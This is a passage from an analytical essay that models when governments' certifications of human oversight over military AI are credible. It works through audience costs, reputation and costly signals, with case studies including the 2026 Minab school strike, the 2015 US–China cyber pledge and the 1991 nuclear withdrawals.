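Autocrats can lose power too, although Fearon expected democracies to have the stronger audiences. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that autocracies can generate audience costs if members of the elite have the motive and the means to act together against the leader, and if foreign governments can see that this could happen. In a statistical analysis of military disputes, she found that democracies were no better than most autocracies at generating these costs. The main exceptions were regimes built around one person, where the elite depends on the leader for its position and often for its safety.

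By this reasoning, a ruling party that can remove its leader may be a real audience, while the courtiers of a personal dictator are not. China has a powerful party, but its leader has abolished his own term limits, so it is unclear how far the party can still remove him. Weeks's second condition requires that an outside government be able to tell, which it would find hard to do.

Weeks's argument supports the credibility of autocracies' threats more than that of their certifications. The elite can see when an autocrat backs down from a public threat, but the people who could punish an autocrat for certifying lax oversight as sound are often generals and party officials who already knew the truth and may have approved the text. They might turn on the leader over a humiliating accident, but probably not for deceiving a rival on their behalf.

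### How the truth about Minab came out

For a democracy, the weakest premise may be that voters find out about a false certification. Military secrecy keeps *q* low, while legislators, inspectors, journalists and official investigations raise it. The 2026 war between the United States and Iran shows both effects.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March but has not published its findings. Most of what the public knows about them comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

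According to these officials, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard base. An analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database. Before the war, staff fed the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources for commanders. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes. Some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is not clear why, and it did not do so here. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and none of their members reviewed the site. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

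Whether these facts would have made a certification false depends on its wording. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show that an AI system decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command that carried out the strike, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, which may be true. The strike would not have falsified a certification that "a human authorises every strike", but it would have falsified one that "our officers check that each target is still what our records say it is".

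The strike was impossible to hide for long. The administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, as reported in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The state of American oversight took far longer to emerge. Bloomberg published the officials' account of Maven and the staff cuts almost seven months after the strike, and that account rests on people readers cannot identify.

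The government slowed scrutiny of the Iran school strike in several ways. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had postponed a related review of its intelligence. The Atlantic, as relayed by the Russian news site 72news.ru, reported that Pete Hegseth, the Defence Secretary, had stopped support for congressional visits to the region unless he personally approved them. The Pentagon rejected requests to visit bases from a Democratic senator and a Republican senator. In October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers told staff that they intended to hold the report until after the congressional elections, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months.

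This last decision matters because voters can punish only what they learn in time. The chance of exposure, *q*, is the product of several chances. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that weak oversight causes a visible disaster, an 80 per cent chance that outsiders trace it to the state responsible, and a 50 per cent chance that the public learns the cause while the leader still has something to lose. Then *q* is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16. With a *K* of 60, the expected penalty is 9.6, just short of the gain of 10, so a lax state lies. If the last chance were 60 per cent, the expected penalty would be about 11.5 and the state would stay silent. A government that can delay a report until after an election may therefore be able to gain from a lie that would otherwise leave it worse off.

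In Congress, by contrast, lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has language with a similar aim. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, has introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth. One charge is that Hegseth weakened the safeguards against civilian deaths, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News, which cited the Associated Press.

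This political damage is real, but nobody has had to prove that the government lied about its oversight to inflict it. Massie complains that Hegseth dismantled the safeguards, and he could make the same complaint if the Pentagon had never claimed to have any. A foreign government watching the affair would learn that a disaster can cause a minister serious trouble, but little about how much a false certification adds to that trouble.

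### A lie told to an adversary

Even a well-informed public may not mind that its government deceived a rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is a public promise, since breaking it could hurt a leader politically. But they think it unclear whether American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain by it.

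They also worry that the advantage from such AI could be so great that no ordinary audience cost would outweigh it. That worry applies less to certifications of oversight. A state with lax oversight that passes for sound may face fewer sensors and fewer crews on alert, but it does not gain global dominance. In the terms used here, *B* is much smaller, so a modest penalty could still deter a lie. The doubt about voters remains, because if they don't care, *K* is close to zero and even a small *B* could outweigh it.

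The evidence is mixed. Patell and Guest themselves cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. In the study by Levy and colleagues, the president's promise to stay out suited the invader, and respondents still disapproved when the president broke it. But the president had made that promise to the American public at least as much as to the invader, so respondents may have minded being misled themselves. The penalty also nearly disappeared once the president cited new information about the national interest, and a leader who had deceived a rival about weapons would surely cite the national interest too.

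A public certification has one advantage over a private promise to an adversary, because the government also makes it to its own citizens. If the government falsely certifies that officers approve every strike, voters who would not mind it deceiving Beijing may object to having been deceived themselves. How many would object is unknown, and some would no doubt accept that the government had to deceive them in order to deceive the enemy.

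### When the victims are the state's own

Domestic audiences seem more likely to punish a false certification when lax oversight kills the state's own soldiers or civilians than when the certification only misleads an adversary. Nobody can defend the certification as a clever deception that served the country after a drone attacks its own side. The people harmed, or their families, are also voters, and they may have relied on the certification when they accepted the weapon's presence.

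Exposure also becomes more likely because some of the witnesses are inside the armed forces and have a grievance. An attack on American troops in Kuwait partly illustrates this, although it did not involve oversight of American AI. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba and killed six soldiers. Hegseth said the next day that it had hit a fortified operations centre. International Business Times UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops* reports that a survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has since told the armed services committees of both houses that leaders dismissed concerns about the post's limited fortifications and failed to plan for drones. He repeated his allegations on television. Senator Richard Blumenthal then demanded a classified briefing and all assessments of the site's protection.

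In the Kuwait case, Ramsbottom, an officer, used his own name to challenge a minister's factual claim about safety, whereas the officials who described the Minab inquiry stayed anonymous. If he is right, the Kuwait case is closer to a false certification than the Minab case. It also suggests that exposure is slow even when the victims are American, since his complaint came more than eight months after the attack. By then the congressional elections were over, though the Democrats had won both houses and signalled they would investigate the conduct of the war.

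Voters may still care about foreign victims. The children killed in Minab have drawn more attention in Congress than most military accidents do, even though they were citizens of a country at war with the United States. But that attention came only after the American targeting error that killed more children than any other this century. A malfunction that killed six people in a foreign town might well go unnoticed at home.

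A rival would like to rely on every claim in a certification, but it has more reason to believe those that voters would punish the government for falsifying. A government has reason to fear its voters if it falsely certifies that its drones obey a recall order, because a drone that ignores the order may kill the people who launched it. It has much less to fear if it falsely certifies that officers check whether a building across the border is still a barracks, because the people who die when nobody checks do not vote in its elections.

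## When a state's reputation is at stake

When a government lies about its drones, other states can stop believing it, even though their citizens can't vote it out. The future credibility it would lose with those states is its *reputational stake*. Unlike an audience cost, this loss doesn't depend on anyone's indignation. Voters may forgive a leader for fooling an enemy, but the enemy has every reason to remember the lie and protects itself by doubting the next certification. Foreign distrust may also outlast the leader and hurt successors who never told the lie.

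### Honesty as an investment

Anne Sartori modelled this kind of discipline in *The Might of the Pen* (2002). Two states face a long series of disputes, and neither can see how much the other cares about the current one. A state can threaten to fight at no cost. If it is bluffing and its opponent gives way, it wins something for nothing. If the opponent calls the bluff, the state backs down, and for some time afterwards its opponents ignore what it says. It then has no cheap way to warn them off when it really would fight. A state with a good record therefore often concedes a small matter honestly so that others will believe it on a large one. (Sartori, in *Research & Publications*, her own list of works, warns of typos in the article's mathematics and refers readers to the appendix of her book.)

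Suppose that in one year out of ten, a state faces an issue on which being believed is worth 10 to it. A good record is then worth an average of 1 a year, and a state that expects to need it for decades would be foolish to risk it over a minor fishing dispute.

This model fits certifications less well when the stakes are high. A state that threatens to fight over something vital is usually telling the truth, because it would fight. But a state's oversight can be lax even when a lot depends on convincing its rival that it is sound. Such a state could be honest for years about minor things, such as the dates of its exercises, and then use the credibility it has built to tell one important lie.

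In *Honest Threats*, Guisinger and Smith (2002) also trace credibility to the future gains from an honest record, but they ask whether that record belongs to the country or to the leader. A new leader inherits the distrust if the record belongs to the country. But if it belongs to the leader, citizens can restore their country's credibility by removing a leader caught bluffing, though only if foreign governments give the next one a fresh start. Citizens then have a reason to remove the leader even if they liked the bluff, which partly answers the doubt about whether voters would punish a lie told to an adversary. Guisinger and Smith conclude that diplomacy works better when leaders are accountable at home.

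### How likely exposure has to be

Suppose a false certification gains a state *g* this year. With probability *q* other governments find out, and the state then loses a benefit of *v* in every later year. A loss next year matters less than a loss today, so we multiply it by *d*, a number below 1. We multiply the loss in the year after that by *d*², and so on. The total loss from exposure is

*L* = *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + …

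Everything after the first term equals the whole sum multiplied by *d*, so *L* = *dv* + *dL*, which gives

*L* = *dv*/(1 − *d*).

Honesty pays if the gain from lying is no greater than the expected loss:

*g* ≤ *q* × *dv*/(1 − *d*).

Let *d* be 0.9 and let *v*, the yearly value of a good record in the example above, be 1. The state then loses 9 if it is exposed. If *g* is 3, honesty is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is at least one in three.

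The next table shows how this result changes for different kinds of state.

| Sender | Gain from lying (*g*) | Loss if exposed | Chance of exposure needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived government with a good record | 3 | 9.0 | 0.33 |
| Leader with four years left in office | 3 | 3.1 | 0.97 |
| State that would gain a decisive military advantage | 12 | 9.0 | none is enough |
| Distrusted state whose rival believes it this once | 3 | 1.8 | none is enough |
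| Distrusted state whose rival barely believes it | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.33 |

The leader in the second row doesn't care what happens to successors, so only four years of losses count. With three years left, the losses would total 2.4, and the leader would lie even if exposure were certain.

A decisive military advantage makes the lie more valuable, and if the lie is worth more than 9, the state will not be deterred however likely exposure is. A state that expected to dominate its rivals might also need their trust less in the future, which would reduce *v*.

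In the last two rows, the state's record is so poor that *v* is only 0.2. The state has little left to lose by lying, but it also gains little, because a rival that barely believes it will barely relax. If distrust shrinks *g* and *v* in the same proportion, the chance of exposure needed for honesty stays at one in three. The danger arises when a rival that generally distrusts a state still believes its certification.

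The formula includes only one chance of exposure, soon after the lie, but logs stay in archives and former operators may talk years later. If a lie brings a one-time gain of 3 and has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed each year, starting now, the expected loss to a long-lived government is about 3.1, just enough to keep it honest. For the leader with four years left, the expected loss from the same risk is only 0.35.

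As with penalties at home, deterring the typical lax state is not enough. Suppose that *g* is spread evenly between 0 and 6 among lax states, with an average of 3. If *q* is one in three, half of them still lie. In the running example, *m* is then 0.5, and the receiver stays on guard. It would relax only if *q* were above 0.44.

### Whether governments remember

All this assumes that other governments hold a state's past against it. Political scientists have argued for thirty years about whether they do, mostly using evidence about threats.

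In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer drew on psychological research into how people explain each other's behaviour. He argued that leaders attribute an adversary's unwelcome actions, such as standing firm, to its character, and its welcome actions, such as backing down, to circumstances. Adversaries can therefore get a reputation for resolve but not for weakness.

In *What causes credibility?* (2001), Press studied American and British archives from the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1958 to 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down, yet its credibility grew. American and British officials worried constantly about their own reputation but judged Moscow by its present power and interests. Press found much the same among German leaders in the 1930s, who believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and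 dismissed them once it shifted. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), he argued that a country's credibility in a crisis "is driven not by its past behavior but rather by its power and interests" (quoted by Dartmouth, then his university, 2014).

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) replied that the critics had looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place. A state that backs down teaches others that it doesn't care much about the issue. By the next crisis, they have already included that lesson in their view of its interests, so nobody needs to mention the earlier episode. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that since the Suez crisis of 1956 Britain had made deals over its colonies instead of fighting, most recently over Rhodesia. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would miss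 this. *What American Credibility Myth?*, in War on the Rocks, similarly describes Saddam Hussein recalling how quickly American forces had left Lebanon after the deaths of some marines.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied which countries get challenged, using a dataset of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. A country that had yielded without using force the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Countries with no part in the original dispute also became more likely to challenge it, but the effect was weaker. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo excluded the country that had won the concession, the increase in the risk of a challenge fell from over 100 per cent to about 60 per cent.

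Countries that back down may be vulnerable in ways the data don't capture, so the data do not prove that reputation caused the challenges. But the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for how often a country got into disputes, and when they compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times. This is stronger evidence than the lack of archival evidence, because the researchers' account explains that lack, while Press's account doesn't explain the later challenges.

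The evidence on whether reputations carry over between issues is less encouraging for certifications. A country that had yielded in a territorial dispute the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding on other matters had a far smaller, statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. By analogy, a government caught lying about its drones might lose much of its credibility on drones and little on trade. Its *v* would then be smaller than the value of its whole diplomatic record.

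Memories also fade. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assumed in their main measure that the effect of backing down shrinks in equal steps to nothing over ten years. If distrust of a liar faded the same way, the state in the baseline example would lose 3.7 from exposure instead of 9, and the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest would rise from 0.33 to 0.81.

Honesty differs from resolve, however, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo leave open how far reputations for honesty generalise. There are two reasons to expect past lies to count for more than past retreats. First, Mercer's theory implies that a rival would attribute a lie to character, because being deceived is unwelcome, but a truthful certification to circumstances. A state could therefore lose a good reputation more easily than earn one. Second, the leaders Press studied could ignore the past because they could count the other side's divisions.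 A rival judging a state's oversight of military AI has nothing comparable to count, and may have to rely on that state's record.

### Whether distrust follows the leader or the country

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, asked 1,804 Americans how likely an imaginary country was to stand firm in a dispute. On average, respondents put the chance at 80 per cent if the country had stood firm in earlier crises and 35 per cent if it had backed down. Much of that gap remained when a different leader had been in charge during those crises. Keeping the same leader widened the gap by 16 percentage points if the leader had very little influence over foreign policy, and by 24 points if the leader had complete control. In a more realistic story about Iran and the United States, it widened the gap by 5 and 11 points respectively.

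This evidence comes from online respondents judging resolve, and foreign ministries may judge honesty differently. If the pattern holds for lies, distrust after a false certification would attach more to the leader in a state where one person controls the armed forces, but any country would bear some of it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a change of leader made no detectable difference to the risk of a challenge. A country that removes a lying leader should therefore expect to recover only part of its reputation at best, which weakens the incentive in Guisinger and Smith's model.

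Even a record of honesty can go out of date. *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori 2016) finds that a state's past behaviour stops influencing later challengers when its willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes. Oversight of military AI can change as quickly, through a software update or a new minister. If a rival confirms years later that a state's 2024 certification was true, the rival learns something about the government's honesty but not much about the drones the state flies now.

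### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The United States and China have already made a promise whose breach outsiders could partly detect. On 16 September 2015, Barack Obama called China's alleged theft of trade secrets by hacking "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Nine days later, Obama and Xi Jinping announced an agreement in Washington.

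According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to set up a hotline. The pledge did not cover spying for military or political purposes.

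In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama also claimed that the US government does not engage in commercial cyber espionage. This was a factual claim about his own side's conduct, so it was closer to a certification than the pledge was. He made clear that he was not relying on China's reputation alone. He said the question was "are words followed by actions?" and kept open the option of sanctioning individuals and companies. According to Obama, Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people.

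Private firms could check to some extent, because a hacked company's own network may contain traces of the intruder. In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, a study of 72 groups it believed were based in China or served the Chinese state. FireEye had identified 262 network compromises since the beginning of 2013, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016). Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that active compromises had fallen from between 60 and 70 a month in 2014 to fewer than ten since the autumn of 2015.

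Security executives and government advisers concluded that China appeared to be keeping its word, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). Intelligence officials quietly agreed that attacks had declined, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

But the hacking had not stopped. FireEye found that 13 groups had broken into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and the middle of 2016. Lawfare lists semiconductor firms and an aerospace company among the victims. Whether these intrusions broke the pledge depends on their purpose. The pledge allowed stealing aircraft designs to help an air force, for example, but not to help a manufacturer, and the traces on a victim's network rarely show which purpose the hackers had.

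Observers also disagreed about why the hacking had declined. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reported that FireEye pointed to Xi's military reforms and centralisation of cyber operations, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure, including the indictment of five members of the Chinese military. Some Obama officials credited the American pressure. Part of the decline may not have been real, since FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. It described the remaining threat as "less voluminous but more focused", and focused intruders may also be better at hiding.

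A government protecting its reputation would have cut back its hacking, but so would one that feared sanctions or wanted to stop its officers from hacking for private profit. The decline in Chinese hacking therefore made it more likely that China was complying, but did not show that it was doing so to protect its reputation. A government that complied only because it feared sanctions might not tell the truth about its oversight of military AI if it faced no sanctions for lying.

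The favourable assessment did not last. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with a long hacking campaign on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the alleged hacking violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the charges. The United States still announced further understandings with China in later years, including those in Lima and Shenzhen. A state accused of breaking a commitment can therefore still reach new understandings, although these do not show that the other government trusts it.

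A false claim about oversight would be harder to expose than a false claim about hacking. A hacked company can search its own computers for evidence without China's cooperation, but the certifying state holds the approval logs.

### What would expose a vague claim

A lie damages a state's reputation only if the facts come out and other governments agree that they contradict what the state claimed. Suppose the facts have a 40 per cent chance of coming out. If the claim is "an officer approves every strike" and a drone turns out to have attacked without approval, perhaps 90 per cent of the governments that matter would call the claim false. If we treat that share as the probability that the state loses its reputation once the facts are out, *q* is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, just enough to deter a long-lived government from a lie worth 3. If the claim is "our forces exercise appropriate human judgement"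 and only a quarter of those governments would call it false, *q* is 0.1. The expected loss is then 0.9, which is less than the lie is worth, so the government gains by lying.

Few facts would clearly refute a state's claim that its officers exercise "appropriate" judgement. If a leaked log shows that they spend nine seconds on each target, the state can answer that nine seconds is appropriate for a system that has passed its tests. Even a massacre might not refute the claim, since people can exercise appropriate judgement and still make terrible mistakes.

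The cyber pledge had similar loopholes. A government that avoids learning about hackers does not "knowingly" support them, and outsiders can seldom prove "intent". Likewise, a minister who never asks to see the approval logs could certify in good faith that human judgement is appropriate.

The best evidence against such a claim would be the state's own view of what is appropriate. If a leaked memo showed that its inspectors had called the officers' checks inadequate a month before the minister certified them, other governments would not need to agree on a definition of "appropriate". The same would be true if a state had published a minimum review time and its logs showed that officers routinely ignored it. A published rule such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 helps a little, because other governments could point to a required test or approval that the state had skipped, unless an exemption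 or waiver applied.

Vague wording should convince the rival less, so it does not necessarily make lying worthwhile. If a vague certification gained the state only 0.5, the expected loss of 0.9 would still deter the lie. The state benefits from vagueness only when its rival reacts to "appropriate human judgement" as it would to "an officer approves every strike".

States with good oversight also have reasons to be vague. One malfunctioning drone would make a claim about "every strike" false, and the government could then lose its reputation over an honest error. A rival can allow for this by asking what the government would consider inappropriate, for example whether nine seconds is too short or whether an officer may approve targets in batches of fifty. The answers would be as unverifiable as the certification, but they would make a log that leaked later much harder for the government to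 explain away.

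## Costly actions that accompany a certification

When a government answers its rival's questions about "appropriate" judgement, it is only making more statements. It could also act, for example by paying for testers, passing a law or giving up a weapon. The sacrifice alone proves nothing, though people tend to trust such acts because of it. An act is evidence of sound oversight only if a state with lax oversight would be less willing to do it, either because the act would burden that state more or because that state would gain less from being believed.

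Suppose a sound state and a lax state would each gain 10 from being believed. The sound state can set up an independent testing body at a cost of 4, which covers salaries and some delay. The lax state would bear the same cost and lose another 8, because the testers would find faults and it would have to repair or withdraw some of its weapons. The sound state would therefore gain 6 overall and the lax state would lose 2, so only the sound state sets up the body, and a rival that sees it can infer the state's type. Now suppose either state can instead build a test range at a cost of 8. Each would gain 2 overall if believed, so both build one and the rival learns nothing, even though the range costs the sound state twice as much as the testing body.

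An act generally separates the types if it costs a sound state less than that state gains from being believed, and costs a lax state more than the lax state gains. If the testing body cost a sound state 11 and a lax state 40, neither would create one, and a rival could infer nothing from its absence. A lax state that feared a pre-emptive strike might value being believed at 15, and would then accept the cost of 12. If it valued being believed at only 6, even the range would separate the types.

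A lax state would also look for a cheaper imitation of the testing body. The body costs the state 12 only if its testers can report what they find and delay a weapon. The state could instead hire agreeable testers, give them a building, and never let their reports delay anything, for about 4. The two bodies would look much the same from abroad, so a rival should care less about the body's budget than about whether it has ever stopped a weapon the generals wanted.

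### Four ways of paying

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can *tie their hands* by creating a penalty they suffer only if they fail to follow through, or *sink costs* by paying up front, for example to mobilise troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

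Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. The other two combinations of these features give two more possible mechanisms.

| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Payment depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
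| **Sender pays later** | Installment costs | Tied hands |

*Installment costs* fall due in the future whether or not the sender keeps its word. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. A sender pays *reducible costs* at once but recovers some of them if it does what it said. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantanamo. The evacuation would have saved lives if he had fought, but would have been largely wasted if he had backed down.

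Real acts often both sink costs and tie hands. Mobilisation sinks costs because the money is spent whatever happens, and it ties hands because it makes victory more likely. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples of tying hands include policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test models. A law would tie a government's hands more tightly. Suppose a parliament requires a human to authorise every strike and the government to report every breach publicly, and that a reported breach would cost the government 40. Even a sound state has malfunctions, so it might face a 2 per cent chance of a breach and an expected cost of 0.8.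 A lax state might face a 30 per cent chance and an expected cost of 12. The law therefore separates the types, as long as the government reports its breaches. If ministers could keep half the breaches secret, a lax state's expected cost would drop to 6 and it would pass the law too. Its rival could not tell from the statute how many breaches went unreported.

CSET's suggestions for sunk costs include large investments in testing infrastructure. A test range is appealing as a signal because satellites can see it, but any state could afford one, as in the opening example. In practice a range is rarely a pure sunk cost, since a state that tests its weapons gets some use out of it. But a lax state might use it just as much, to check how far its drones fly and how much damage they do.

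CSET's list of installment costs includes tools that account for the chips in data centres and sustained verification of AI systems. The nearest equivalent for a certification is a permanent testing staff. Suppose the staff costs a sound state 1 a year for ten years and a lax one 2 a year, because the testers keep finding faults. Discounted at the rate used earlier for reputation (*d* = 0.9), the costs are 5.9 and 11.7, so the types separate. But a lax state could hire the staff, wait for its rival to dismantle some sensors, and dismiss them after two years, at which point it would have paid only 3.4. Quek points out that installments create their own commitment problem when the sender can stop paying them, and that the sender may need to tie its hands to solve it. A rival can protect itself by relaxing in stages for as long as the payments continue.

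CSET's examples of reducible costs include investment in interpretable models, AI whose workings people can follow. Suppose a state spends 12 on software that shows officers why the machine proposes each target. If the officers use it, the state recovers 9 through fewer mistaken strikes, so its net cost is 3. A lax state whose officers click past the explanations recovers nothing, and it would not spend 12 to gain the 10 that being believed is worth to it. But it would buy a smaller package that costs 6 and returns 4.5 to states that use it, because 6 is less than 10. It might also find a program with similar screens and worthless explanations for 4.

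| Mechanism | Military AI example | Cost to a sound state | Cost to a lax state | Cost of a cheap copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Law with public reports of breaches | 0.8 | 12 | 6, if half the breaches stay secret |
| Sunk cost | Test range | 8 | 8 | no copy needed |
| Installment costs | Testing staff for ten years | 5.9 | 11.7 | 3.4, if the state dismisses them after two |
| Reducible cost | Software that explains each target | 3 | 12 | 4, if the explanations are worthless |

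Three of these acts would distinguish a sound state from a lax one if the lax state had to do them properly, but none does if it can use the copy in the last column and its rival cannot tell the difference. The demanding part of each act is also hard for a rival to see, such as an officer stopping to read the screen or a report that embarrasses a general. A sound state could show more of this, but CSET warns that transparency for signalling conflicts with security, which is also why test reports and approval logs stay secret.

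### How people judged the four kinds of cost

Quek tested the mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They all read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each then read about one mechanism, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

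| Mechanism | Costless | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Threats with a high cost were significantly more credible than costless ones for every mechanism except installments, where the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). A low cost helped only when it was reducible. For the other three mechanisms, the average rating was slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, but not significantly. One explanation, which Quek takes from Fearon, is that a half-hearted signal suggests a lack of resolve. If rivals think the same way about oversight, a government that backs its certification with a short training course may be no better off than one that just certifies.

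Quek's striking result for reducible costs should be read with some caution. The average rating for a costless signal ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on which mechanism respondents had read about, even though the signal was costless in every case. Respondents were apparently reacting to the wording as well as to the cost. The rating for reducible costs rose the most partly because it started the lowest, and at a high cost it was almost the same as the rating for tied hands.

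The scores in the high-cost column fit the theory rather well. Tied hands and reducible costs, which both make X lose more by backing down than by fighting, each scored about 4.9. Sunk and installment costs, which don't affect that choice, scored about 4.3. A rival judging a certification might likewise give more weight to a penalty that depends on the state's conduct than to money that is gone whatever the state does.

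However, these respondents were judging a threat, and Quek told them exactly what it cost. A rival has to guess what a testing body costs a government that might be lax. The rival may also fail to act on an informative signal. In Quek's earlier signalling-game experiments, determined players were more likely to pay a sunk cost, but opponents gave way equally often to players who had paid and players who had not.

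### The withdrawals of 1991

Governments have backed unverified declarations with visible acts before. On 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures in response on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia the following January. These parallel declarations, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, involved no treaty or inspectors.

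After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control thousands of small nuclear warheads spread across a disintegrating Soviet Union. Bush withdrew American warheads partly because he hoped this would give Gorbachev a reason to collect the Soviet ones.

Outsiders could see some of what followed. The United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from South Korea, whose president declared in December 1991 that the country had none on its soil. By May 1992, Russia had moved the tactical warheads in Ukraine and other former Soviet republics to its own territory, and the new governments of those republics had a strong interest in knowing whether the warheads were gone. But foreign inspectors could not count the warheads Russia then destroyed, and the United States has since accused Russia of failing to keep some of its promises.

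The visible withdrawals were good evidence of where the warheads were, but much weaker evidence that Russia would destroy them, because a Russia that meant to keep every warhead would also have wanted them out of Ukraine. The withdrawals did not meet the separation condition, since they were about as burdensome for an honest Russia as for a dishonest one, and both had their own reasons to carry them out.

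A state that certifies its military AI could also pull its autonomous drones back from a border, at the loss of some military advantage. Neighbouring states, or others using satellites, might confirm that the drones had left. The withdrawal would be useful to a rival that feared an accidental attack across that border. But it would reveal little about whether officers check the targets that the drones propose elsewhere, because a state can move its drones just as easily if its officers are careless.

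The declarations still helped foreign governments interpret the withdrawals. A convoy of warheads leaving Ukraine could have been a routine transfer or a preparation for war, but governments knew from the announcement what to expect and what else to look for. A certification can also help governments interpret a visible act, if it is precise enough to predict that act.

### When actions point the other way

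Some actions make a certification less credible. A rival judging such an action has to estimate how much more often a lax state would take it than a careful one would. Recent American decisions show how difficult that can be.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees realistic trials of new weapons and reports on them to Congress, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. Two months earlier, *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, had called rigorous methods for ensuring that military AI complies with policy "more critical than ever". Hegseth said the office had redundant functions, and the armed services do have their own testers. If he was right, the cut removed duplication without weakening oversight. But a state that wanted to field AI quickly with less scrutiny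 would have made the same cut. The services want their weapons approved, and Congress created the office in the 1980s because it did not trust them to evaluate their own weapons.

In early 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over whether the Pentagon should tie its hands by accepting limits on its use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic would not let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to any lawful use, though its officials said they did not want to use AI for either purpose. When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

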